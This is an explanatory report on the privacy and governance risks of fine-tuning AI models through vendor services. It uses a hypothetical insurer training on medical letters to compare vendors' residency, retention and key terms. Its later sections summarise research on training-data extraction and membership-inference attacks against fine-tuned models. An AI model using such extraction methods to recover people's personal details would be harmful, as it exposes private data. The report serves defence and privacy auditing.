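# Security and governance risks of fine-tuning models through a vendor's service

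## What a managed fine-tuning service does and what it leaves behind

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. A company might fine-tune a general language model to write in the company's style, sort documents into the company's categories, or handle medical or legal vocabulary. The original model is called the base model, and the result is the tuned model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

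Training a large model takes more computing hardware than most companies have, so many hand the job to a vendor. The customer sends examples, and the vendor trains the model on its own machines. In most cases, the vendor then keeps the tuned model and runs it for the customer. This saves a good deal of engineering, but it leaves the examples and the model trained on them on computers the customer doesn't control, and in more copies than the customer might expect from uploading a single file.

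In a hypothetical case, a European insurer wants an assistant for its claims department that reads policyholders' letters and drafts replies. The insurer has 20,000 old letters and the replies its claims handlers sent. The letters, which nobody wrote with AI training in mind, contain names and medical details such as diagnoses, operations and doctors' notes.

### From upload to use

Fine-tuning starts with a file of training examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, an undated guide for developers, and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* both specify JSONL, a text format with one complete example on each line. For the insurer, each line would hold a standing instruction to the assistant, one letter, and the handler's reply. Both companies set a minimum of ten examples and suggest starting with 50 good ones. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands for serious use, but warns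 that a large amount of unfiltered internal data can produce a worse model than expected. The insurer may therefore not need to send all 20,000 letters, and the vendor would not receive any that it leaves out.

Where the file goes depends on the service. OpenAI copies it to its own platform. Microsoft stores it in the customer's area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon's cloud arm AWS, the customer puts the file in a storage "bucket" in its own account and gives Bedrock permission to read it, according to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. Google's tuning jobs also read from a bucket, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains. The customer decides who may open the file in its bucket, though the cloud company still owns the disks. Tinker, a service from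 the start-up Thinking Machines, needs no uploaded file. A short script on the customer's computer reads the dataset and sends it piece by piece to the vendor's processors, as Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains.

The vendor's software then checks the file. On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, the checks at upload cover the file's format, character encoding and size, which must be under 512 MB. They don't look for sensitive content, so a file full of diagnoses can pass.

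Next, software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, because a model computes with numbers. A person cannot read the result, but the matching tokeniser can turn it back into text, including any policyholder's name. For this reason, Fireworks AI, a company that rents out training and serving capacity, tells its customers that the conversion is neither anonymisation nor encryption.

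Training repeats a short cycle, called a step. The model takes in a batch of examples and predicts each handler's reply token by token. A formula called the loss measures how far the predictions were from the actual replies. A routine called the optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. With Microsoft's automatic setting, a batch is 0.2% of the training set, which for the insurer means 40 letters, so an epoch takes 500 steps. In a run of three epochs, each letter contributes to three weight updates. Microsoft says training takes minutes to hours.

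OpenAI and Microsoft save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's trained state, at the end of each epoch and keep the last three. They keep earlier checkpoints in case the model overfits, meaning that after too many epochs it begins to reproduce its examples instead of learning what they have in common. An earlier checkpoint may then handle new letters better. Each checkpoint is a working model. Google Cloud gives each one its own endpoint, an address to which programs can send requests, unless the customer asks for only the last checkpoint. The insurer may therefore not realize that it has made several claims assistants.

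To choose among the versions of the model, the insurer tests each one on letters held back from training. Microsoft reports the loss and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly for both the training letters and the held-back ones. If the two sets of figures diverge, the model is probably overfitting. OpenAI and Microsoft also run automatic safety tests before a tuned model can be deployed.

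Deployment makes the chosen version available for use. At OpenAI, the customer puts the tuned model's ID in its requests, just as it would for a base model. On Foundry, the customer has to create a deployment, which Microsoft charges for by the hour. If the deployment goes more than 15 days without a request, Microsoft deletes it but keeps the tuned model, which the customer can deploy again at any time. An abandoned pilot project can therefore leave behind an unused and perhaps forgotten model trained on medical letters. If the pilot succeeds, every incoming letter and every draft adds personal data to the vendor's machines, on top of whatever the training left there.

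### Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

The insurer's job uses supervised fine-tuning. The customer supplies inputs with the outputs it wants, and the model learns to produce similar outputs. Microsoft advises most customers to start with this method.

In preference fine-tuning, which vendors usually offer as direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Training makes answers like the better ones more likely. This method suits qualities that a claims handler would recognise but would struggle to write down as a rule, such as tact in a rejection letter.

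In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from ready-made ones. A grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Microsoft recommends it for fields with clear right and wrong answers, and for models that already show some competence. The insurer might use it to teach a model to calculate payouts from the terms of a policy.

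The choice of method also affects what the job leaves behind. A preference dataset contains the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. Reinforcement fine-tuning produces generated answers and scores from a grader. On Bedrock, the grader can be the customer's own code or another model that acts as judge, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. A judge model has to read the generated answers, including any names in them.

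### How an adapter works

The training cycle could adjust every weight in the base model, but Microsoft and Thinking Machines use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, alongside them. Google's tuning jobs have a setting for adapter size.

A language model keeps most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. If W is one such matrix, LoRA puts in its place

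W' = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices and BA is their product. W stays frozen and training changes only B and A. (Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor, which adds nothing to the count of weights.) The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A, and the customer or the vendor sets it before training.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so each has 65,536 weights. Together they give the adapter 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the original number. Doubling the rank would double the adapter's size.

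The method leaves the original matrix W unchanged and uses the low-rank product BA to represent the change to it. Microsoft's description of the method as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one is therefore a little loose. BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the adapter can shift every weight in W. It cannot shift each one independently, because the change is a sum of 16 patterns, each the product of one column of B and one row of A.

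How much this limits the tuned model depends on the task. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives a rule of thumb from Tinker's documentation that LoRA works well as long as the adapter has at least as many weights as the training answers have tokens. If the insurer's 20,000 replies average 300 tokens, they total 6 million tokens, and adapters on 46 matrices of the size above would be enough. Large models have hundreds of matrices, so by this rule an adapter can have more than enough weights for the insurer's data and still be small compared with the base model.

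Because adapters are small, one base model can serve many customers. The University of Virginia estimates that a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB in the common 16-bit format. At the ratio worked out above, an adapter for the whole model would take about 0.11 GB. Serving a hundred customers would therefore take 1,400 GB of memory if each had a complete model, but only about 25 GB if they shared one base model and each had an adapter.

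Google's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), a white paper, describes how the company's service was designed to share a base model among customers as of July 2023. The service loaded the frozen base weights once, at startup. For each request, it fetched the customer's adapter from storage and sent it to the base model with the prompt. The base model applied the adapter for that request only and returned the answer. Google stated that this neither modified the base model nor stored the request. Customers could therefore share a base model while keeping their adapters separate, provided that the software attached the right adapter every time.

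An adapter is also useless without the base model it was made for, because B and A describe changes to that model's W.

### The artefacts and who holds them

By the time the claims assistant goes live, the fine-tuning job has produced several artifacts, and the insurer has seen only some of them.

| Artefact | Contents | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source file, and any validation file | Letters and replies as plain text | The customer's own cloud account on Bedrock, Google and Foundry; the vendor at OpenAI; the customer's own computer with Tinker |
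| Transformed dataset | The same text as token numbers, in batches | The vendor, in memory, queues and buffers |
| Checkpoints | Trained weights from several points in the run | The vendor |
| Optimiser state | Running averages for every trained weight | The vendor, often inside a checkpoint |
| Final adapter or tuned model | The finished weights | The vendor; some services let the customer download a copy |
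| Logs and training metrics | Timings, loss figures, error messages | Both: the customer sees the metrics, the vendor keeps its own diagnostics |
| Evaluation results | Scores and pass marks, sometimes with sample outputs | The customer's storage or the vendor's job record, depending on the service |

According to AWS, a Bedrock fine-tuning job leaves the training data and metrics in the customer's buckets but puts the tuned model in a bucket that AWS controls. The insurer would therefore control the storage that holds its letters, but not the storage that holds the model trained on them.

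The optimiser state serves only to resume training where it stopped. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, so the adapter of 131,072 weights comes with another 262,144 numbers. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes three ways to save a run: with the optimiser state, for more training later; without it, for answering requests; and in a form the customer can download and use elsewhere. A customer who uses all three has three sets of saved weights trained on the same letters.

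Logs deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Most of what they contain, such as token counts and timings, is harmless, but Fireworks AI acknowledges that an error message can include information from the request that caused it. It also acknowledges that some copies of the batch may remain for a time after an operation finishes, and it describes checkpoints and adapters as sensitive products of training rather than anonymised copies of the dataset. Fireworks AI is describing only one of its own products, but there is no obvious reason to expect other vendors' queues and error messages to behave differently.

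### Three arrangements

How many companies could access these artefacts depends on who made the base model and on whether anyone can download its weights (an open-weight model) or the maker keeps them private (a closed model).

In the simplest arrangement, the maker of a closed model also tunes it. OpenAI tunes its models on its own platform, but it now accepts jobs only from existing customers and, according to its published timetable, will stop accepting those on 6 January 2027. Google tunes Gemini on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, and Amazon tunes its Nova models on Bedrock. The insurer deals with one company, which is both model provider and vendor.

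A cloud company may also tune a closed model that a different company made. As of May 2026, Foundry's list included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The insurer will want to know whether the model's maker sees its letters, and both cloud companies promise that it does not. Microsoft, in a privacy statement whose latest listed change dates from October 2025, says it hosts the models in its own environment and does not make training data available to OpenAI. AWS says it copies each provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the providers cannot enter.

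When a customer tunes an open-weight model on rented infrastructure, the vendor mainly supplies the processors and the software that runs them. Tinker works this way, since it tunes only open-weight models. So does Fireworks AI, whose chief executive, Lin Qiao, promotes tuning open models in a discussion that HubSite 365's *Azure OpenAI* summarises. Because the base model is public, a customer who can obtain the adapter can run the two together on other machines, which is impossible with a closed model.

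Foundry and Bedrock fit more than one of these descriptions. In May 2026, Foundry also offered previews of models from the open-weight Llama and Qwen families and of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. Bedrock tunes several Llama models, and in February 2026 it added reinforcement fine-tuning for a Qwen model and gpt-oss-20b, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). A security team therefore learns very little from "we tune on Bedrock" or "we tune an OpenAI model" unless it knows both the exact model and the platform.

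Other companies can fine-tune some closed models, as the lists from Microsoft and AWS show, but mostly not the strongest ones. In May 2026, the newest OpenAI model that Foundry offered for tuning was GPT-5, in a private preview, and the identifier of the only Claude model on Bedrock's list dates it to March 2024. Press coverage tends to overlook these exceptions. For example, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) contrasts open models with closed ones that other companies cannot fine-tune.

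Most of the newer offers are open-weight. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, and opened it for fine-tuning on Tinker the same day (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights, and gave customisation with a company's own data as one reason to choose it. If the insurer starts its project now and wants a recent model, it will probably tune an open-weight one, and it will have to decide for itself whose machines should hold the letters during tuning.

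## Where training data is stored and how long it is kept

Whichever machines the insurer chooses, it will want to know where the vendor stores the policyholders' letters, where it processes them, how long it keeps them, and who can decrypt them. Companies often combine these four questions into one, such as "Does our data stay in Europe?"

Data "at rest" is data saved on a disk. To process it, the vendor has to copy it into the memory of a machine that may be in another country. A data residency commitment specifies the region where the vendor stores data, but it may not cover where the vendor processes it. Whoever controls the encryption key decides who can decrypt the data. Retention is how long the vendor keeps a piece of data. It may end on a fixed date, when a job finishes or when the customer chooses to delete the data.

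### Why one good answer does not settle the rest

Google's terms separate storage from processing most plainly. Google Cloud says in an undated guide from the period of its Gemini 2.5 models that it stores the transformed dataset and the tuned model in the region where the customer starts the tuning job. During tuning, however, it may move the computing to other US or EU regions with available processors, without the customer seeing any sign of it. An insurer that picked an EU region would know where its letters were stored but not where the training took place, and Google's wording does not rule out the United States.

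OpenAI also treats storage and processing separately, and what it offers depends on the region. A page it revised after 24 September 2026 lists ten regions where approved customers can have their content stored, but OpenAI offers to run models locally in only three of them, the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a British company chooses storage in the United Kingdom, OpenAI may therefore still process its requests, and temporarily store some content, elsewhere. OpenAI includes fine-tuning of four older models in its residency programme, but its promise of regional processing refers to inference, which means running a finished model. The insurer would have to ask whether training also stays in Europe.

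Even a good promise about retention can be just as narrow. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps none of the customer's training or validation data after the fine-tuning job ends, according to AWS's undated guide *Encryption of custom models*. That promise is stronger than most, but it doesn't cover the original letters in the insurer's own bucket or the tuned model in AWS's. AWS warns that a tuned model can repeat some of its training data, so AWS may still hold some of what the letters contained after the job ends.

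### Zero data retention

Some vendors offer "zero data retention", but it covers only certain functions of their service, often excluding fine-tuning.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can contain customers' prompts and the model's answers, for up to 30 days. With zero data retention, which customers must apply for, OpenAI leaves customer content out of those logs and stops storing conversations sent through its main endpoints. Zero data retention does not cover the endpoints for uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs and evaluations, where OpenAI keeps data until the customer deletes it.

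Suppose the insurer had this arrangement. OpenAI would keep no lasting copy of a new letter that a claims handler sent to the assistant. If the same letter were in the training file, it would stay at OpenAI indefinitely unless the insurer deleted the file or had set an expiry date when uploading it. Letters used to test the model would stay as well. Customers who stop tuning when OpenAI closes the service in January 2027 would be wise to check what data they still have stored there.

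OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the zero data retention exemption for ordinary requests from specific models and customers after written notice, for example to investigate severe risks. It keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings.

Fireworks AI also has different retention rules for inference and training. By default, it applies zero data retention to inference and holds prompts and answers only in temporary memory, except in one interface that stores responses. For its Training API, in which the customer's own program sends batches of examples, it keeps standard checkpoints and customer-visible logs for 30 days. Internal error records, performance profiles, exported models and backups follow other schedules, which customers must ask their account team about. Turning text into tokens does not anonymise it,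 so the insurer's duties to its policyholders also cover these records.

### The terms side by side

The table lists what each vendor promises about fine-tuning. A dash means the vendor makes no promise on that point in the document concerned, though it may elsewhere.

| Vendor | Where it stores the data | Where it processes the data | How long it keeps the data | Who controls the key | Date of terms |
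|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the selected region, for approved customers | Inference in the region for the US, Europe and the UAE; training not specified | Training files and job data until deleted; abuse logs up to 30 days | OpenAI, or the customer as an option | Undated, after 24 September 2026 |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Source file in the customer's bucket; tuned model in AWS's | – | No training data after the job; tuned model until deleted | AWS, or the customer as an option | Undated, after May 2024 |
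| Google Cloud | In the region of the tuning job | Possibly in other US or EU regions | – | – | Undated, Gemini 2.5 period |
| Fireworks AI (Training API) | – | – | Standard checkpoints and visible logs 30 days; other records vary | – | Undated |
| Microsoft, Standard training | In the region of the customer's Foundry resource | In the same region | Until the customer deletes it | Microsoft, with a customer key as an option | May 2026; retention and keys October 2025 |
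| Microsoft, Global training | In the customer's geography, with copies in the training region | Wherever Microsoft runs the job | Until the customer deletes it | As above | As above |
| Microsoft, Developer training | No residency guarantee | No residency guarantee | Until the customer deletes it | As above, though previews may lack customer keys | As above |

Retention can also end sooner than a customer would like. Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, an undated part of its customer contract, the company may treat an inactive custom model in Azure AI Services as if the customer's subscription had expired. A model counts as inactive after 90 days in which the customer has not called it, modified it, kept a current access key for it, or signed in. But Microsoft tells customers in its fine-tuning guide that they can redeploy an unused tuned model at any time. The insurer should ask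 which rule applies if it expects to resume its pilot after shelving it.

### Microsoft's Global Training

Microsoft's three training tiers need more explanation, because its general privacy page gives a different impression from its fine-tuning guide.

Microsoft released a trial version of Global Training in May 2025. It was cheaper than Standard training and available from more regions. In *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2025) warned customers that Microsoft might copy their training data and the resulting model weights to another Azure region. Customers who needed data residency were to use Standard training, which Microsoft then offered in two US regions and in Sweden.

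Microsoft says on its general privacy page, last changed in October 2025, that it stores uploaded data, including fine-tuning files, in the same geography as the customer's resource. (A geography can contain several regions.) Microsoft adds that models and features in preview might not meet all of these conditions. That exception reconciled the two statements for a few months, while Global Training was in preview.

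Global Training left preview in October 2025, when Microsoft made it generally available (Microsoft, 2025), and Microsoft extended it to another model, o4-mini, in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). The exception for previews therefore can't be the reason data in an established service would leave the customer's geography.

Microsoft's fine-tuning guide, as it stood in May 2026, gives the most specific rules. Under it, Standard training takes place in the region of the customer's resource, with data residency guaranteed. With Global training, Microsoft copies data and weights to the region where the training happens. It had previously warned only that it "may" copy them. Developer training, which runs on idle capacity and can stop and resume at any time, has no residency guarantee.

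Microsoft uses the word "Global" for two different things, which causes some of the confusion. Global *training* sends the training data and the weights to another region. In a Global *deployment*, which is for using a finished model, Microsoft says it may process requests in any geography where it runs that model but keeps stored data in the customer's own geography. A reader of the privacy page could easily assume that stored data stays there during Global training too.

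The contract leaves some doubt. Microsoft promises to keep customer data at rest within the chosen geography for its core Azure services, including the Foundry models it sells itself, but not for previews. The insurer could argue that this promise also covers Global training. Microsoft could reply that a copy made for a training run is not data at rest, or that the destination was in the same geography. A company handling medical letters shouldn't have to rely on winning that argument. The safest reading of the current rule is that only Standard training keeps the data in place.

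In May 2026, Sweden Central was the only European region where Microsoft listed Standard training, and only for OpenAI's closed models. The open-weight models, such as Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-20b, had no Standard option, so an insurer that wanted to tune a recent one on Foundry would have had to give up the residency guarantee.

Even after a Standard training run in Sweden, new letters can be processed elsewhere, depending on how the model is deployed. Microsoft offers a cheap Developer deployment for testing tuned models, but it does not provide data residency. When Microsoft announced this option in 2025, the automatic deployment feature, which puts a model into service as soon as training ends, offered Global or Developer. An engineer who chose either could have kept the 20,000 training letters in Sweden and then sent the test letters out of Europe. With a "data zone" deployment, if the resource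 is in an EU country, Microsoft processes requests in that country or another EU member state.

Microsoft also has a broader commitment, the EU Data Boundary, to both store and process customer data in the EU and EFTA countries. It applies only when the customer deploys the service in a region inside the boundary, and it excludes preview services. Even then, Microsoft staff elsewhere may connect remotely to keep the systems running, and the company may send limited data out to deal with security threats. Microsoft also stated in July 2024 that global deployments may lead to processing outside the boundary.

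### Customer-managed keys

Vendors generally encrypt stored data, but if they also control the key, encryption gives the customer little power over them. Bedrock offers the option of a customer-managed key, which the customer controls and can withdraw. Without one, AWS encrypts the tuned model with its own key, and the customer can't view or manage that key or audit its use.

If the insurer wants its own key, it creates one in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), writes a policy that sets out who may use it, and names the key when it submits the fine-tuning job. According to AWS, Bedrock then obtains a "grant", a permission to use the key for certain operations.

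Bedrock encrypts the model's files with a data key that it gets from KMS, rather than directly with the insurer's key. KMS also supplies a copy of the data key encrypted under the insurer's key. When Bedrock later needs the model, it sends that encrypted copy back to KMS for decryption. Without permission to use the insurer's key, Bedrock cannot recover the data key and so cannot read the model.

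Bedrock keeps the primary grant while the tuned model is in use and gives it up when the customer deletes the model. For individual tasks, such as training or copying a model, Bedrock creates secondary grants that have fewer permissions and end when the task does. The insurer can follow Bedrock's requests to KMS in AWS's logs.

The insurer can withdraw access by revoking the grant or changing the key's policy. AWS says Bedrock can then no longer access the model encrypted with that key, although a policy change may take a short time to spread through the system. The insurer could do this if it fell out with AWS or suspected a breach, but its own claims department would lose the assistant too.

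A customer's encryption key cannot protect data while the vendor is processing that data. The processors need unencrypted data to train or run a model, so Bedrock must have permission to decrypt it for as long as the work lasts. Microsoft acknowledges this when it says that tuned models are encrypted at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". A customer key therefore protects mainly against someone who obtains the stored files without permission to use the key, and much less against someone who has taken control of the running service.

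Weights that Bedrock has already loaded into memory don't need decrypting again, so a live model may keep answering after its key is revoked, and the insurer should find out for how long. It also needs to know what the key covers. On Bedrock, a copy of the tuned model can have a different key, and the original letters follow the encryption settings of the insurer's bucket, so revoking the first key would lock neither. OpenAI supports customer keys for stored data in general, but not for fine-tuning on images.

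### When a court overrides deletion

Deletion periods usually have an exception for legal obligations. OpenAI's 30-day limit on abuse logs, for instance, applies unless the law requires a longer period. In 2025, a copyright case triggered that exception, and OpenAI stored data from a large share of its customers for months longer.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. The Times and other news organisations wanted OpenAI to keep users' chats as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

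According to OpenAI's notice to users that month, the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as business customers who connected their own software to its models through the API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests under zero data retention, since OpenAI had no stored copy of those requests to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Judge Wang signed on 9 October. The company resumed its normal deletion schedule, except for certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved, so a chat that a user deleted in June could remain in storage.

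The order's wording covered model output but not the files that customers had uploaded for training. Drafts that a tuned model wrote through the ordinary API would have counted as output. If the claims assistant had been running at OpenAI that summer without zero data retention, its replies about policyholders' illnesses would probably have gone into the preserved logs, even though the insurer was not involved in the lawsuit.

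A future court order could require OpenAI to preserve training files. Fine-tuning at OpenAI is not eligible for zero data retention, so the company would still have those files unless the customer had already deleted them. Storing them in Europe wouldn't reliably protect them, because a US court can require a US company to preserve data it controls abroad. The insurer can reduce its exposure by deleting the training file as soon as it no longer needs it, since the vendor cannot preserve a file it has already erased.

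### What the insurer should get in writing

A vendor can change a web page at any time, and the general promises above leave gaps that matter for medical letters. Before it uploads anything, the insurer should ask the vendor to put the following into the contract:

- **Locations.** The vendor should name the storage region and the processing region separately for the training file, the checkpoints, the tuned model and live requests. On Foundry, the contract should name the training tier and the deployment type, because "hosted in Sweden" would settle neither.
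- **Retention periods.** For each item, the vendor should state how many days it keeps it and what starts the count. "30 days" could run from the upload, the end of the job or the customer's request to delete. The answer should cover backups, error records and any copies in a training region.
- **Zero data retention.** If the vendor offers it, the contract should list the functions it covers and say whether fine-tuning and evaluation are among them. The vendor should also give notice before it withdraws the arrangement.
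- **Keys.** The vendor should say which items the customer's key encrypts, and how long a live model can go on answering after the customer revokes it.
- **Legal orders.** The vendor should tell the insurer promptly if a court or authority requires it to keep the insurer's data, unless the law forbids this, and confirm when normal deletion has resumed.
- **Conflicting documents.** The contract should say which text prevails. Microsoft, for example, gives its Data Protection Addendum priority over the other terms of the customer's licensing agreement. The insurer should also keep a dated copy of every web page it relied on.

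## What a tuned model retains after its training data is deleted

Deleting the training file removes the data from the vendor's storage but does not undo the changes that training made to the model's weights. AWS advises Bedrock customers who have trained a model on confidential data by mistake to delete the model, filter the confidential data out of the dataset and create a new model. This means replacing the whole model, even if only one record was confidential.

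A single policyholder's request could therefore require the insurer to rebuild its claims assistant, depending on how much the model can reveal about that person and how regulators treat the risk of such disclosure.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model trained on claims letters learns patterns that many letters share, such as how a handler acknowledges a claim. It can also learn details that appear in only one letter, such as a phone number. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce, or reveal facts about, particular training examples.

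To separate the two kinds of learning, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split a dataset in half and train one model on each half. For each token of a sensitive detail, they calculate

log p(token | model trained on the record) − log p(token | model trained on the other half)

Shared patterns raise both probabilities and cancel out. Whatever remains comes from the record itself.

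Extraction means getting memorised text out of a model. Typically the attacker enters the words that came before a detail in the training data and checks whether the model continues with the detail. Membership inference only aims to find out whether a record was in the training set. This can still do harm. For example, if an insurer tuned a model on its claims records, finding that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that they had made a claim.

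Success at detecting which records a model was trained on doesn't predict success at extracting them. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) used a membership test introduced in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026). It scored the test by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test scored above 0.96 on several models, but only 0.544 when used to predict which training records an attacker could extract. An insurer that ran only a membership test would learn that its letters had left traces in the model, but not whose details the assistant might reproduce.

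### What attackers recovered in recent experiments

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran the experiment closest to the insurer's situation in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. They took medical questions and answers from Reddit and added exchanges containing invented names, email addresses, birth dates and cities. They then tuned all 7 billion weights of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B and attacked the checkpoint from the fifth epoch, which had the lowest loss on held-out data.

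The attacker knew a person's name and could see the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token. With 50 guesses, the attacker found the right email address for 15.85% of people. Using the base model, which had never seen the data, the attacker found 7.88%, because many addresses can be guessed from a name. Fine-tuning added about 8 percentage points. With five guesses, it added 2.1 points, or 6.7 if the attacker also had the person's record with the personal details blacked out. Birth dates were much harder to recover. With 50 guesses and the blacked-out record, the attacker found 2.56% of them.

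Keeping the weights private did not prevent this. Furukawa and Oprea also tuned Google's closed Gemini-2.5-Flash for five epochs through its API. Given only a name, their attacker found 13.18% of email addresses in 50 guesses, compared with 5.45% for the base model. The API supplied probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which is more information than an attacker would get from an assistant that shows only finished text.

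*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports leakage from a different kind of language model, LLaDA-8B, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Before fine-tuning, attacks recovered almost nothing from a collection of Enron emails. After five epochs of fine-tuning on those emails, 18% to 35% of what the attacks produced was correct.

Results from real hospital records are less alarming. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared only in the inputs, not in the plans. They then prompted the tuned and base models with the text before each name and its first letter. The tuned model completed 91 names correctly and the base model 25, but each produced only 15 different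 names. Without the first letter, each model got one name right.

The insurer's job falls between these cases. Its policyholders' letters are only inputs, but the replies the model learns to write usually repeat the claimant's name and often mention the treatment. Furukawa and Oprea put personal details into the replies because training optimises the reply tokens directly.

### Repetition, number of epochs and adapter size

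Noor and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, in a training set of about 83,000 examples. They trained rank-16 adapters for three epochs on four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, then prompted each model with the text that had preceded each address or number.

The risk rose steeply with repetition, but at a different point for each model. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 46.9% of the details that had appeared five times and 88.1% of those that had appeared ten times. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% and 64.4%. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the details that had appeared ten times but 61.7% of those that had appeared fifty times. To rule out that some details were easier to learn, the researchers retrained Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at each frequency. It reproduced none of them after one appearance,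 36% after five and 90% after ten.

Ordinary correspondence produces this kind of repetition. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an email address in a signature, which appears in every message and quoted reply. In that study, attackers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in a base model's original training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times.

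Two other studies seem to contradict the finding. In the hospital records, Szep and colleagues found that a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Some of the most frequent names appeared in document headers, which were irrelevant to the task, and the model memorised these names only at a learning rate ten times higher. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten epochs and found almost no copying with LoRA, even when each paper appeared 20 times. With full fine-tuning and the same repetition, more than half of the output paraphrased the training data.

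The studies used very different attacks. Wang and Li had each model write 1,000 texts from an almost empty prompt and looked for plagiarised passages, whereas Noor and colleagues tried to extract one specific detail by supplying the words before it. A model that passes the first test can still fail the second. Noor and colleagues also varied how often the details appeared while keeping the details themselves the same, so their study is better evidence that repetition causes leakage. The hospital study shows that, in real records, the number of repetitions is a poor guide to whose data is at risk.

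More epochs also increase memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that it kept rising after the epoch with the lowest validation loss and levelled off at roughly ten times that epoch. Stopping at the lowest loss prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details. In one test, 1% of the examples contained a random number that the model could learn only by memorising it. The other 99% kept improving the overall loss, so training continued and the model memorised the random numbers almost perfectly. A model could memorise a policyholder's unusual illness in much the same way, without any sign of it in the insurer's loss figures.

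The evidence on adapters is mixed, but most of it suggests that LoRA reduces memorisation. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) measured up to ten times less memorisation on medical records with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but some remained. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with an adapter's rank and then levels off. When Szep and colleagues increased the rank eightfold, the total number of names they extracted stayed the same, but the number of different names rose. The high extraction rates that Noor and colleagues measured also came from adapters. A small adapter therefore doesn't guarantee privacy. The adapter described earlier has 131,072 weights, which take up about 262,000 bytes in 16-bit format, while a 20-character email address takes up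 only 20 bytes.

### Removing identifiers and duplicates

The surest way to keep a phone number out of the weights is to leave it out of the training file. Software can search for personal details and replace them with labels such as PERSON, but it makes mistakes. When Furukawa and Oprea used Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, it missed nearly half of the mentions of locations and masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates.

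Masking also made the model less useful. On tasks that required personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor, the model trained on masked data gave a usable answer only 64.3% of the time and otherwise wrote labels where the details belonged. That would be a serious fault in a claims assistant that drafts letters. The insurer could replace real names and addresses with invented ones, which would keep the examples natural, but the software would still have to find the real ones first. Even a perfectly masked letter may identify someone through a rare diagnosis and the date of an accident.

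Removing duplicates takes little effort, and the steep rise between one and ten appearances suggests it is worthwhile. But software that looks for identical letters will miss a signature repeated across six different letters. The insurer should count how often each name, address and policy number appears across the whole file, and remove quoted messages and signatures.

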